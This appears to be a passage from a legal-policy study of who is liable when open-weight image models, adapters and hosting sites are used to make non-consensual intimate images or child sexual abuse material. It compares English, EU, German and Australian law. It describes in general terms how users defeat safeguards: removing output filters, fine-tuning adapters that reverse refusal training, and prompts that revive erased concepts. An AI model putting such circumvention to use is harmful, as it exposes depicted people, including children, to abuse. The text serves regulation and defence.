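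Adapters create a further difficulty because they need not form a chain. In the actor's case, the studio and the pornography developer worked separately, and neither modified the other's file. The last person to change anything was D, who is already the principal. The rule therefore works well when a model passes from one developer to the next, but gives very little guidance when a user assembles parts at home.

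### The European Union's compute threshold

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are separate from its ban on nudification systems, have a different test for when a modifier takes on a developer's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modifier used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

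The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one basic calculation. The guidelines estimate the total as

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's maximum speed and U the share of that speed actually used. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator with a billion parameters that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At 300 trillion operations a second and 50 per cent utilisation, the calculation is

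200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

A third of that is about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 66,667 hours on one such chip. The table compares this with two smaller training runs, generously assuming that a hobbyist's graphics card is as fast as the chips in the example.

| Training run | Chip-hours | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 200,000 | 300% |
| A modification at the threshold | 66,667 | 100% |
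| Eight chips running for a week | 1,344 | 2% |
| An adapter trained in 15 minutes | 0.25 | 0.0004% |

B would have to train about 267,000 such adapters to use the computing power that the threshold requires for one modification. If a modifier does not know and cannot estimate the original figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, but this makes no practical difference to B.

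The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold, although its guidelines are not binding and a court could find that a small modification had changed a model's capabilities significantly. The Commission designed the test to decide who should write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data, and a modifier who reaches the threshold has these duties only for the modification. Computing power is a reasonable measure for those purposes but a poor measure of the danger to the person depicted, because training an adapter to depict one child takes very little of it. B's distance from the threshold is therefore not a sign that B has no responsibility under criminal law.

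### When responsibility could return to A

A can no longer rely on its distance from the fine-tuning if it does the work itself. Suppose A sells a service that trains an adapter from photographs a customer uploads. The customer chooses the woman, but A's computers make the adapter. The Commission's guidelines suggest that control over the weights may help decide who modified a model, and give fine-tuning through a developer's online interface as an example. The guidelines do not bind an English court, but it could easily find that A had made the adapter or had supplied a service for making it. A's guilt would still depend on the purpose of the service.

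If A included B's adapter in its own installer or promoted it in an official gallery, A would be supplying the adapter as well as the base model, and could no longer claim that it did not know about B.

The third possibility does not require A to do anything after release. Responsibility shifts to a modifier because the modification contributed to the crime, so the argument weakens if the base model could have produced a similar picture without it. Wang and colleagues tested 170 derivatives and 18 base models on the same prompts for harmful images, and had another AI model score the images from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The base models averaged 3.07 and the derivatives 3.12. On prompts that matched their advertised specialities, the derivatives averaged 3.42, though some of that increase may reflect the choice of prompts. The test covered violence and other subjects as well as sex, so it cannot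 show what A's model would do, but it suggests that a derivative does not always account for most of the harm.

Newer methods may not need an adapter maker. Cui and colleagues explain that a user can now start with a single photograph, whereas an adapter of a particular person once needed about 20. They estimate that 56 per cent of the sexual fakes they found on 4chan depicted people who were not celebrities, though the exact share is uncertain because their software for identifying celebrities was right only 88 per cent of the time on a test set. A user who starts with one photograph may still rely on a model that somebody has fine-tuned for nudity in general. But if A's own release can turn an ordinary photograph into an intimate image, there is no B to whom responsibility could shift.

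In the original example, D needed B's adapter to depict this woman, which helps A's defence. But the adapter does not explain the nudity, because B trained it on photographs of her clothed and D added nothing else. The ability to generate nudity must have come from A's model, even though its training data was filtered. A prosecutor who wanted to argue that A was liable after all would start with this point.

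## What must a site that hosts models do?

B's adapter reached D through C, which stored the file and listed it in its search results. Without a special rule, C could be liable under the English tool offences. A site that lets people download a generator of intimate images is arguably supplying it, which section 66I forbids. A site that keeps a CSAM generator on its servers arguably possesses it, which will be an offence under section 46A once that section is in force. Parliament therefore gave hosts an exemption that depends on what they know and how quickly they act.

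### The English rule on knowledge and removal

The exemptions are in sections 66K and 46B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserted. They use almost the same words. A provider of an internet service commits no offence by storing a file that a user uploaded if:

- the user was not acting under the provider's authority or control;
- the provider did not know, when the user uploaded the file, that it was or contained a generator; and
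- the provider removed the file or disabled access to it promptly once it knew.

"Storing" must include letting other people download the file, since a duty to disable access would otherwise make little sense. The exemption covers anyone who offers a service over the internet, so a volunteer running a small archive has the same protection as a large company.

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, only actual knowledge counts against a host, which can have cause to suspect that it holds a CSAM generator and still be exempt. A private person who has one must prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. The difference is reasonable, because a site with millions of files always has cause to suspect some of them. The defences also contain the words "to prove", which the exemptions lack, so the prosecution may have to show that a host is not exempt. This is uncertain,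 because English courts sometimes make the accused establish an exception.

To be liable, a host probably needs to know only the facts about a file, not how the law classifies it. If a moderator has read a listing that advertises a file for undressing women, the company would struggle to argue that nobody realised the file was legally a generator. English courts also treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out.

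The sections do not define "promptly". American law gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported image, which is a sensible guide but does not bind an English court. A host that reacts too slowly loses the exemption but is not automatically guilty, because the prosecution still has to prove the offence.

### The rule in the European Union and Germany

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a host that has no actual knowledge of illegal content and acts quickly once it learns of any. A host also loses protection from damages claims if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that German law applies Article 6 to criminal liability too, so a court may treat an operator that knowingly leaves users' CSAM in place as intentionally helping to store it.

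The same rule should apply to a stored model, but only if the model itself is illegal. Few member states have a tool offence for images of adults, so an adapter like B's may not be illegal content in much of the Union.

Under Article 16, a report from the public gives a host actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A report of a listing that advertises abuse images easily meets that test, but a report that an adapter depicts a private woman may not if she is fully clothed in every sample picture. Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor, and Article 7 allows a host to search voluntarily without losing its protection for that reason alone. The English sections contain no such assurance, though a host that promptly removes what it finds should not need one.

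Section 127 of Germany's criminal code also makes it an offence to operate an online trading platform whose purpose is to enable or promote crimes. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think it might apply to a platform for sharing models made to generate CSAM, but courts have not yet settled its scope. A forum that exists to exchange adapters for generating images of abuse victims would be much easier to prosecute than a general host, which has a different purpose even if some of its users are criminals.

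### When a host does more than store

Hugging Face lets users build small applications, called Spaces, that run models on its servers. In 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on the site. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that seven of them undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt and that only 3 per cent had any moderation. The 3 per cent must refer to a larger group than the nine. According to *73 % des requêtes sont à caractère sexuel*, nearly three-quarters of requests were sexual, though a few heavy users could account for many of those requests. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos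 and the media regulator Arcom.

The English exemption covers storing a file but does not mention running it. When a Space turns a photograph into a nude, the host's computers do the processing. Hugging Face could argue that it only rents out computing power and that whoever built the Space supplies the service. That argument is good until someone tells the company what a particular Space does. If it then keeps running the Space, a reasonable person might well conclude that it is supplying a service for that use. EU law may be more favourable to hosts, because the Digital Services Act counts cloud computing as a form of hosting.

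A host can also go beyond storage by promoting a file. In a 2011 case between L'Oréal and eBay, the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace could not rely on the hosting exemption for offers it had helped to present or promote. Civitai promoted models in several ways. Wagner and Cetinic describe a virtual currency that users could give to model makers as a reward, votes to feature models in the site's own image generator, and a leaderboard for people who made models of celebrities. An English court might see the leaderboard as encouragement unrelated to storing files.

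A host can pay an uploader without controlling them. For example, a general reward for popular uploads leaves uploaders free to choose what to make. But if a host commissions a particular adapter and specifies what it should do, the uploader looks much more like a contractor, and the exemption may not apply.

Hosts sometimes ignore obvious signs. Wagner and Cetinic found that one of the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai in January 2025 had "nudify" in its name and about 363,000 downloads. A site that ranks its adapters by popularity would struggle to persuade a court that nobody there had noticed. Civitai's flag for models of real people is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the site had identified a likeness, which can have many uses.

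The most serious new English offence for hosts applies only to those who intend to facilitate child sexual abuse. Section 77 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which was also not in force on 25 August, carries up to ten years in prison for running, maintaining or moderating an internet service for that purpose. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the offence more broadly, referring to people who provide or moderate sites "which are being used" for abuse, which could include a careless host.

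### Australia's duties for model distribution platforms

Australia imposes duties on hosts even before they learn about a particular file. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, wrote binding rules that include a specific category for these sites. The regulator's industry standard for *Designated Internet Services* (2024) defines a "model distribution platform" as a service whose purposes include making machine learning models available and which lets users upload them. The Commissioner registered the standard on 21 June 2024, and it took effect on 22 December. It applies to foreign sites so far as they serve people in Australia.

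A platform's terms must require account holders, for each model they upload, to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people will use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or terrorist propaganda. If the platform learns of a breach, it must enforce those terms, and in court it must produce evidence of what it did. If it learns that somebody in Australia has used a model to generate such material, it must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model. It must also have systems that effectively deter and disrupt such use.

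Users must be able to report an image made with a model from the site, even if the image is not on the site. A parent who finds such an image on a child's phone could complain to the site that distributed the model. The site must acknowledge the complaint promptly, investigate it and explain the outcome.

Under Australian law, a model distribution platform does not normally have to carry out a risk assessment or scan its servers for known CSAM. It is also exempt from the stricter rules for generative AI services, including regular testing of models, even if it lets users run the models on its site. This is more lenient than the English exemption, which covers only storage.

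The standard's main weakness is that it omits intimate images of adults, though it covers child sexual exploitation, terrorism, violence and drugs. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) also names model distribution platforms, but it deals with pornography and other age-restricted material, not consent.

eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025) puts the maximum civil penalty at 30,000 penalty units for an individual and five times that for a corporation. At A$330 a unit, this is A$9.9 million and A$49.5 million per contravention. The guidance adds that eSafety generally pursues systemic failures rather than isolated incidents.

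Developers have lighter duties than hosts. The guidance puts upstream model developers in the lowest risk tier, and eSafety's *Fact sheet Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024) explains that the regulator removed several of their obligations after respondents called them disproportionate. However, if A uploads its model to C, the standard also affects A through C's terms, which must require A to minimise the risk of abuse.

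### What changed at Hugging Face

In November 2025 eSafety (2025) announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance. All account holders must now take steps to minimise the risks of the models they upload. Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to make exploitation material, including images of real children and abuse survivors. The regulator compared model hosts to app stores, because both control how software reaches the public.

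The standard had by then required such terms for about eleven months. The new terms can do little to stop an anonymous uploader who ignores them, but under them Hugging Face must now act on breaches, and eSafety warns that it could seek penalties if the company does not. AI Forensics ran its tests eight months later. ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026) reports that the site's models could produce nude images of minors as well as adults. This suggests that many uploaders had still not taken the required steps, though the report does not establish how Hugging Face responded to individual breaches.

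| | England and Wales | EU Digital Services Act | Australian standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the host knows of a problem** | No duty in sections 66K and 46B | Offer a way to report illegal content | Set terms, take complaints, deter and disrupt abuse |
| **After it knows** | Remove promptly | Remove quickly | Take appropriate action |
| **Models for intimate images of adults** | Covered | Only if the model is illegal under other law | Not covered |
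| **If the host fails** | Loses its exemption from the tool offences | Loses its exemption from national law | Civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million |

### Civitai's rules and the models that moved

For most of its early history, Civitai allowed adapters of real people but banned explicit images of them. As Wagner and Cetinic point out, however, Civitai could not control what people made with an adapter after downloading it.

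In 2025 the site changed its terms to exclude anything "based on the likeness of real people", living or dead, famous or private. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) dates the change to April, and the news site 404 Media covered it in May. The ban is much easier to enforce because a moderator only has to decide whether an adapter depicts a real person, not guess how somebody will use it. The ban also removes adapters that fans and satirists used lawfully.

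Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai explained the ban mainly as compliance with regulation. This leaves open whether payment companies also pressed for it. They have the means to do so, since a site that sells subscriptions or credits depends on them. Ding and colleagues report that in 2025, 47 American attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to refuse sellers of deepfake tools and to look for such sellers themselves. A payment company can act quickly because it doesn't have to prove a crime, but this also makes its mistakes hard to challenge. A site that fears losing its income may ban lawful adult work along with the abuse.

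The ban did not remove copies that people had already downloaded, and many of the removed models reappeared on Hugging Face, whose policy already prohibited sexual material made without consent. Wagner and Cetinic observe that such a policy depends on reports and on moderation at a very large scale, so models can stay online under obscure names or in pieces. Removal still makes a difference, because a casual user who cannot find an adapter in a search may not look for it on a message board.

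### Why the file itself reveals so little

Hugging Face hosts about three million models, according to ABC Color. Spending five minutes on each would take one moderator 250,000 hours, or roughly 140 years of full-time work. A five-minute check of the file alone would also achieve little.

An adapter consists of layer names and tables of numbers, which look much the same whether it was trained on photographs of a person or an animal. Training spreads information about a face or a naked body across many layers, so no single number represents either, and the effect appears only when software combines the adapter with a base model. A host can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and compare it with the hashes of known abusive models. This finds only exact copies, because changing one number in the file changes the hash.

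The obvious way for a host to check an adapter is to run it and look at the images. If the adapter was made for CSAM, a test that confirms this creates an illegal image. Briefly's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability* describes a British plan to let designated AI companies and child safety organisations test whether models can generate CSAM. The plan would not help a small host without that designation.

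### Finding abusive models without making images

Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that does not require a picture. Wagner and Cetinic found terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors in about 5.6 per cent of the models whose training captions they could read. A host could check every upload for such terms with little effort. But the captions can be wrong, and the researchers could identify the captioning software for only about 11,000 of the models they examined. An uploader who knows about the captions can also delete them.

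They also tried to identify the people the adapters depicted. They cleaned up the file names, used a program to extract personal names, and asked three language models to identify each person. They kept an answer only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. After they merged duplicates, 8,243 people remained. The method is useful for enforcing a ban like Civitai's, but it works only for people with a public record. It would probably miss the woman in B's adapter, who is not famous and has the most to fear from strangers who seek out her likeness.

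A more direct approach would measure what the adapter has learned. A tester can calculate the noise-estimation error, which training reduces, without generating anything. In principle, the tester takes a lawful photograph, adds known noise ε and compares the errors with and without the adapter Δ:

G = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_{θ+Δ}(x_t, t, c)‖².

If G averages clearly above zero over many noise samples, the adapter has probably learned something about pictures like this one. The woman could supply a photograph of herself and ask C to check a suspicious file. But C would need to know whom to look for, and using the same test to find CSAM might require a collection of CSAM.

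The result would also depend on the base model, as Suriyakumar and colleagues' argument about adapters implies. An adapter that seems harmless with one base model may behave differently with another.

Even a good detector can flag more harmless adapters than abusive ones. Suppose that 2,000 of a site's 200,000 adapters are abusive, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag 1,900 abusive adapters and 3,960 harmless ones, so about two flags in three would be wrong. A flag is therefore a reason to look at a listing, but it is not knowledge in the sense of section 66K. A host that never looks at its flags is in a weaker position, because a court may decide that it was avoiding finding out.

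### Hosts among the other points of intervention

Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind AI-generated NCII. They sorted the technologies into eleven categories, which fill five roles: creating images, distributing them, helping people discover them, providing infrastructure and collecting payment. They class sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai as "developer platforms", a category within infrastructure.

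| Point of intervention | Evidence of its importance in Ding and colleagues' study | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Model hosts** | They store both base models and adapters | Copies already downloaded |
| **App stores** | A 2026 search found 55 undressing apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's | Websites and downloadable models |
| **Cloud and network companies** | Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudify sites | Models on home computers |
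| **Search engines** | Searches for undressing apps returned working tools | Direct links and private groups |
| **Payment companies** | Nudify services depend on paying customers | Free tools |

Unlike the others, a host can remove a model before a home user or a nudify business obtains it. How much this would reduce abuse is unknown. Ding and colleagues knew of no study of which models nudify apps run on, so nobody can say how many apps would be affected by removing a particular model. Pressure elsewhere has sometimes worked quickly. MrDeepFakes, a site with over 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off and it lost data.

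American legislators have largely overlooked model hosts. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found only five that explicitly applied to technology companies, none of which they classed as aimed at developer platforms. They read Minnesota's later law as mainly about nudify apps, although its rule on downloads could also apply to a model host.

### Applying the rules to C

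C is in a strong position in England. Even if B's adapter is a generator, B uploaded it independently, no staff member has looked at it, and nobody has complained. C knows that other uploaders break its rules, but that is not knowledge about this file. Listing the adapter automatically in search results is probably part of ordinary storage. Featuring it on the front page would be harder to justify as storage.

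Suppose the woman finds the adapter and writes to C. Her message proves that B used her likeness without permission, but not that the adapter is for making intimate images. C could lawfully leave the adapter up if C honestly and correctly concluded that it was for something else. Relying on that conclusion would be a foolish risk to take for a stranger's file, particularly if she also sent D's picture. C should remove the adapter within a day or two and check whether B has uploaded other versions.

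If D had used B's adapter in an image generator on C's own site, C would have run the model that made the picture, and the storage exemption would not cover that. C would have to argue instead that it had not supplied its service for that use, or that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images.

Under Australia's 2024 standard, C would have no duty to act on the woman's complaint, because she is an adult. If the adapter depicted a fifteen-year-old and somebody in Australia had used it to make abuse images, C would have to act as soon as it learned of this. C should have had suitable terms and a way to complain in place before anybody complained.

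## Do safeguards that users can remove count in law?

A's defence has relied heavily on three safeguards: the filtered training data, the output filter and the licence. How much they count in A's favour depends on which country's standard applies and on what a user has to do to defeat each one. D ignored the licence, ran the model without the output filter and still generated the picture. C can delete B's adapter within a day, but D will still have A's model and can keep running it without the filter.

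### Three standards

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, someone who supplied an intimate image generator can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps to prevent the thing being used" on people who have not consented. The test concerns effort, so a step can count even if it failed. A filter that anyone can switch off costs little to add and stops some people, so a developer who left it out might lose the defence for that reason alone. But including it is not enough if the developer neglected another reasonable step, such as removing sexual images from the training data.

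A prosecutor could argue that the most effective step was to keep the weights private and offer a hosted service. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend this to developers, because a host can update its moderation and shut the model down. If English courts required hosting, nobody who publishes weights could use the defence. That would be harsh on developers of general-purpose models, though they should rarely need the defence, since they do not supply the model for use as a generator. The argument is much stronger against developers of models built to make intimate images, because a hosted service can check that the person in a photograph has agreed and a downloaded file cannot. A developer who releases the weights of such a model will struggle to prove the defence, whatever filters come with it.

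The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains no equivalent defence for CSAM generators. Under section 46A, safeguards help a developer only as evidence of what the model was made for.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires "reasonable and adequate" measures. A provider must allow for foreseeable ways round its safeguards, but does not have to answer for those that need a "significant technical modification". If an ordinary user can disable a measure, a regulator should judge the system as it behaves afterwards. The English defence has no exception for significant modifications, so a developer may have to take reasonable steps against fine-tuning too.

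As Mojica-Hanke and colleagues read German law, the publisher's moderation must be state of the art when the user downloads the model, and it must reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates. A removable safeguard could meet the first requirement if nobody knows how to make one that lasts, because it may then be the best available. It would still have to meet the second, although the authors do not say how much risk is tolerable.

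| | England, section 66I | EU, Article 5 | German study |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | All reasonable steps | Reasonable and adequate measures | State-of-the-art moderation and a tolerable remaining risk |
| **Who has to prove the point** | The accused | The regulator, though the provider should be able to demonstrate that its measures work | The prosecution, as part of proving intent |
| **Is a filter that users can switch off enough?** | No, if the developer could reasonably have done more | No, if the system readily produces the material without it | Only if nothing better existed and the remaining risk was tolerable |
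| **Does a user's fine-tuning count against the developer?** | Yes, if a reasonable step would have hindered it | Not if it is a significant technical modification | Possibly, if better protection was available at the time of download |

### Filtering the training data

A user cannot switch off a filter that the developer applied to the training data. Creţu and colleagues tested how well this protects against CSAM. Removing abuse images alone is not enough, because a model can combine things that it learned separately. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, demonstrated this with harmless images. They trained small models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blonde people in glasses. The models could still generate blonde people in glasses if they were trained on enough pictures of each kind. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children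 and on adult pornography might combine those too.

Creţu and colleagues therefore tried to remove all pictures of children from a dataset. They compared more than 20 automated ways of finding these pictures, and the best found 94 per cent. In a dataset of billions of pictures, the 6 per cent it missed would amount to millions.

The team then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a lawful substitute for CSAM and asked people to judge the images. With a filtered model, a user needed at most 12 prompts to have a high probability of getting such a picture, though the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. After the team fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 pictures of children, users needed about as many prompts as with unfiltered models, and the age gap fell to two years.

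Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. The second conclusion holds for users who are willing to fine-tune, but someone who downloads a model and only writes prompts faces the same obstacle as the user of a hosted service, so filtering still gives a little protection against them. Using glasses as a substitute for sexual content also leaves some doubt, since glasses are a small addition to a face and a sexual scene may be harder to combine with a child.

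Filtering makes a model less useful. The filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds and were less likely to show a young woman when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". Creţu and colleagues also describe an earlier project that removed every picture of a person and then could not get its model to draw anyone. That is the most convincing protection they describe, but few people want an image generator with that limitation.

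For intimate images of adults, a developer who wants to keep people in the model has to filter nudity instead. Creţu and colleagues avoided filtering sexually explicit conduct because it is harder to define than childhood. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 filtered out training pictures that scored highly for explicit content, yet researchers later obtained explicit images from the model. A's filtering may have had the same weakness, because D's picture needed nudity that B's adapter did not supply.

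Under the EU ban, A is responsible for whatever its filtered model produces from prompts alone. Whether A is also responsible for what the model produces after a user fine-tunes it is harder to decide, because it depends on whether the significance of a change is measured by effort or by technical size. Training an adapter typically takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor, so it hardly seems significant in terms of effort. The better reading is that technical size is the test, and on that reading careful filtering can satisfy the EU standard even though a capable user can undo it.

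Creţu and colleagues propose a much stricter target for open-weight models, under which adapting one for misuse should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch. None of the three legal standards clearly requires that much.

### Changing the finished weights

A developer who finds a problem after training can try to erase the concept from the weights. One method uses the model's own noise estimates. For an unwanted caption c and a harmless caption c′, the developer adjusts the weights from θ to θ′ until

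ε_θ′(x_t, t, c) ≈ ε_θ(x_t, t, c′).

The model then treats a request for the unwanted subject roughly like a request for the harmless one. The developer needs only a description of the subject, not pictures of it, which is a great advantage when the pictures are illegal.

Kale and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, find that carefully worded prompts can still bring back an erased concept, and that concept erasure gives the developer only a probability that the concept is gone. Only retraining without the offending data guarantees that the data has no effect, and that can be too slow and expensive. Even retraining would not stop a model from combining two lawful concepts. Erasure can also damage harmless uses where concepts overlap. For example, a model that has lost the ability to depict children's bodies may be worse at medical illustrations.

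Refusal training takes fewer resources than retraining, but a cautious model may also refuse to make images for a life-drawing class or a breast-cancer leaflet. Image generators are particularly vulnerable to prompts that disguise what the user wants, and Kale and colleagues report that further fine-tuning easily reverses refusal training. They base this on earlier studies, so it is stronger evidence that refusal training is fragile in general than of how long it lasts in any particular image model. They describe the assessment of text-to-video models as broadly unexplored.

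A provider cannot use the EU cut-off if a well-known prompting trick defeats its model's refusals, because a prompt does not modify the model. It has a better argument if the refusals fail only after a user has retrained the model. English law may be stricter. A developer that knew a few minutes' training would remove the refusals could not easily claim to have taken all reasonable steps if it had relied on the refusals alone.

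### Training a model to resist modification

Some researchers try to make the weights hard to misuse. During training, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a prohibited purpose, then adjusts the weights so that the attacker makes little progress. The developer wants the model to do well on lawful tasks, but to do badly on the prohibited task after the attacker's fine-tuning. In the most ambitious version, which Kale and colleagues call a self-destructing model, the model degrades when someone tries to fine-tune it for the prohibited purpose.

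Researchers have tried to make diffusion models resist harmful fine-tuning, but their methods are not yet well suited to preventing CSAM. The developer usually has to train against the task it wants to block, which for CSAM would require illegal pictures. An offender can also fine-tune on two lawful subjects, such as children and adult nudity. A model that resisted training on either subject would frustrate many lawful users, and hardly anyone has explored how to block only the combination. Most methods also assume that the attacker retrains the whole model. Kale and colleagues found a lack of defences against adapters, which offenders commonly use.

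A developer who releases an image model without this protection is therefore unlikely to fall below the state of the art in Germany or to neglect a reasonable step in England. That could change quickly if a method began to work against adapters, especially in Germany, where the state of the art is assessed at the time of each download.

The EU cut-off gives developers less incentive to work on methods that make fine-tuning harder. If fine-tuning is a significant modification, a provider gains nothing under Article 5 by using these methods, however much they would protect the people depicted.

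### Filters outside the weights

Prompt and output filters do not change the model, so they do not reduce image quality, but they block some lawful requests. Their accuracy is harder to establish for CSAM than for most subjects because a good classifier needs examples of what offenders ask for and produce. Most organisations cannot lawfully hold such examples, and no public benchmark exists.

Users who run a model on their own computers can remove its filters. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) advises providers to prioritise training data filtering, input and output classifiers, and content moderation. That is sensible advice for a hosted service, but only the training data filtering is certain to remain in effect once somebody has downloaded the weights.

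A removable filter still has some legal value. It shows that A did not intend the model to produce such pictures, and D's decision to run the model without it is evidence of what D intended. It also stops people who would give up after a refusal. But it cannot show that the model is safe when someone like D runs it without the filter.

### What developers say they do before release

Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the developer of Stable Diffusion to release models in phases when the risks are unknown, watch for abuse before launching them broadly, and include a child safety section in the model card that describes each model. These promises are general, and a court would want to know what the company had done, tested and found for a particular model.

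Phased release can suit open weights. A could offer the model as a hosted service for three months, study what people tried to make, and only then decide whether to publish the weights. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also recommend staged releases. However, early users could not switch off the filter or fine-tune the model, so A would learn little from the trial about what happens after download.

Thorn's *Safety by design one year of progress* argues that companies must apply the same safeguards to open-weight models as to closed ones. Its examples are cleaning the training data, letting users report problems and documenting tests for misuse. These are a fair minimum because a developer can do all of them without controlling the user's computer. Thorn also wants companies to pay for research into safeguards that still work after someone modifies the model.

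In December 2025, Thorn and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint safety protocol for developers and model hosts. Thorn (2025) says it covers a model's whole life, from training to hosting and moderation. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, AISI describes it as practical and proportionate, and hopes it will become an industry baseline. A minister recommended it to Parliament the following month, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

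The protocol is the closest British developers have to an official list of reasonable steps, but it concerns CSAM, while the defence of all reasonable steps applies only to generators of adult images. A court could still use it as evidence, since cleaning the training data and responding to reports help in both cases. A developer would struggle to explain ignoring the protocol, but following it would not prove that they had done everything reasonable to protect adults.

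### Which success rate should a court consider?

Suppose that testers send prohibited requests to a model. With its safeguards on, 1 per cent succeed, and with the safeguards off, 40 per cent do. Suppose also that 5 per cent of users remove the safeguards, and that everyone makes the same number of prohibited requests. The average success rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%.

The developer could truthfully say that its safeguards had prevented about 93 per cent of the successes that would otherwise have occurred. But people who remove the safeguards would still succeed 40 per cent of the time, the same rate as without safeguards, and this small group would produce about two-thirds of all the prohibited pictures.

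Assuming that everyone makes the same number of prohibited requests also favours the developer, because people often remove a filter to get what it blocks. If those who remove it make a share s of all prohibited requests, the average success rate is 1% + s × 39%. When s is 80%, the average rises to 32.2% and the safeguards prevent only about a fifth of the successes.

Creţu and colleagues measure a model's security as the time a user needs to modify it, plus the time per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. The table makes the difference more concrete by applying this measure to the invented model, assuming independent attempts of ten seconds each.

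| | Success rate | Attempts for a 95% chance | Time spent on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards on** | 1% | 299 | About 50 minutes |
| **Safeguards removed** | 40% | 6 | One minute |

If removing the safeguards takes ten minutes, a determined user will probably have a picture they were meant to block within a minute of removing them. Even with the safeguards in place, the model only delays someone willing to keep trying for an hour, though many people would give up sooner.

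If a prosecutor accuses the developer of helping a particular user who removed the safeguards, the court should start with the 40 per cent figure, because that is how the model performed for the person who committed the crime. The model's refusals to thousands of other people do not reduce the help this user received, though they may show that the developer did not intend to help.

Under the EU ban, a regulator should use 40 per cent if removing the safeguards is not a significant technical modification, and 1 per cent if it is. The average describes neither situation. Under Recital 12, measures should reduce the likelihood "in each specific case", which also fits poorly with an average, although the phrase could refer to each system rather than each user.

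To decide whether a developer took all reasonable steps, a court in England would need to know what another step could have achieved. If better filtering of the training data would have cut the 40 per cent to 10 at a modest cost, leaving it out is a serious failure. But 40 per cent alone should not defeat the defence if no available measure would have changed the figure much.

The average is most useful for judging a release's overall harm. A legislator deciding whether to restrict open-weight models would need it, along with the number of requests and the likelihood that users would turn to another model. A developer should also publish the separate rates, because a low average can hide the people who cause most of the harm.

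Measuring the higher rate has a legal drawback. In Germany, a report showing 40 per cent could help to prove that the publisher recognised the risk. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues similarly think that risk assessments under the AI Act may affect whether a court finds intent. But refusing to measure is also risky, because a publisher with technical expertise can hardly claim to have been unaware of the danger. Measuring the risk and acting on the result protects the publisher better.

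### When the test is itself a crime

For CSAM, a developer may be unable to measure either rate lawfully. English courts treat causing an indecent image of a child to exist as making it, and a tester who deliberately asks for one knows what the picture is likely to show. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2025) said that the law made it difficult to test AI products without committing an offence. A tester with good reason to expect a refusal might argue that the picture was unexpected, but that argument is weakest for models with poor safeguards, which most need testing.

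American developers have the same problem. Kale and colleagues explain that the organisations that receive reports of CSAM are allowed to hold it but not to test whether a model can generate it. Only law enforcement is allowed to do that, and it might lack the money or expertise. Some developers say they test substitutes, and others say they avoid the subject entirely.

A developer can test a model without making an illegal picture of a child by checking separately whether it can depict clothed children and nude adults. If it does both well, experiments on combining concepts suggest that it may be able to produce CSAM, but they don't show how often or after how many attempts. If it cannot depict one of the two, that is reassuring evidence.

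### The British testing defence

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) proposed letting approved developers and charities test models directly, with tests that could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. In *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, Hanson explained that an earlier clause of the Bill had allowed testing only for CSAM, and that the new clauses replaced it with a wider power that also covers advice on grooming children.

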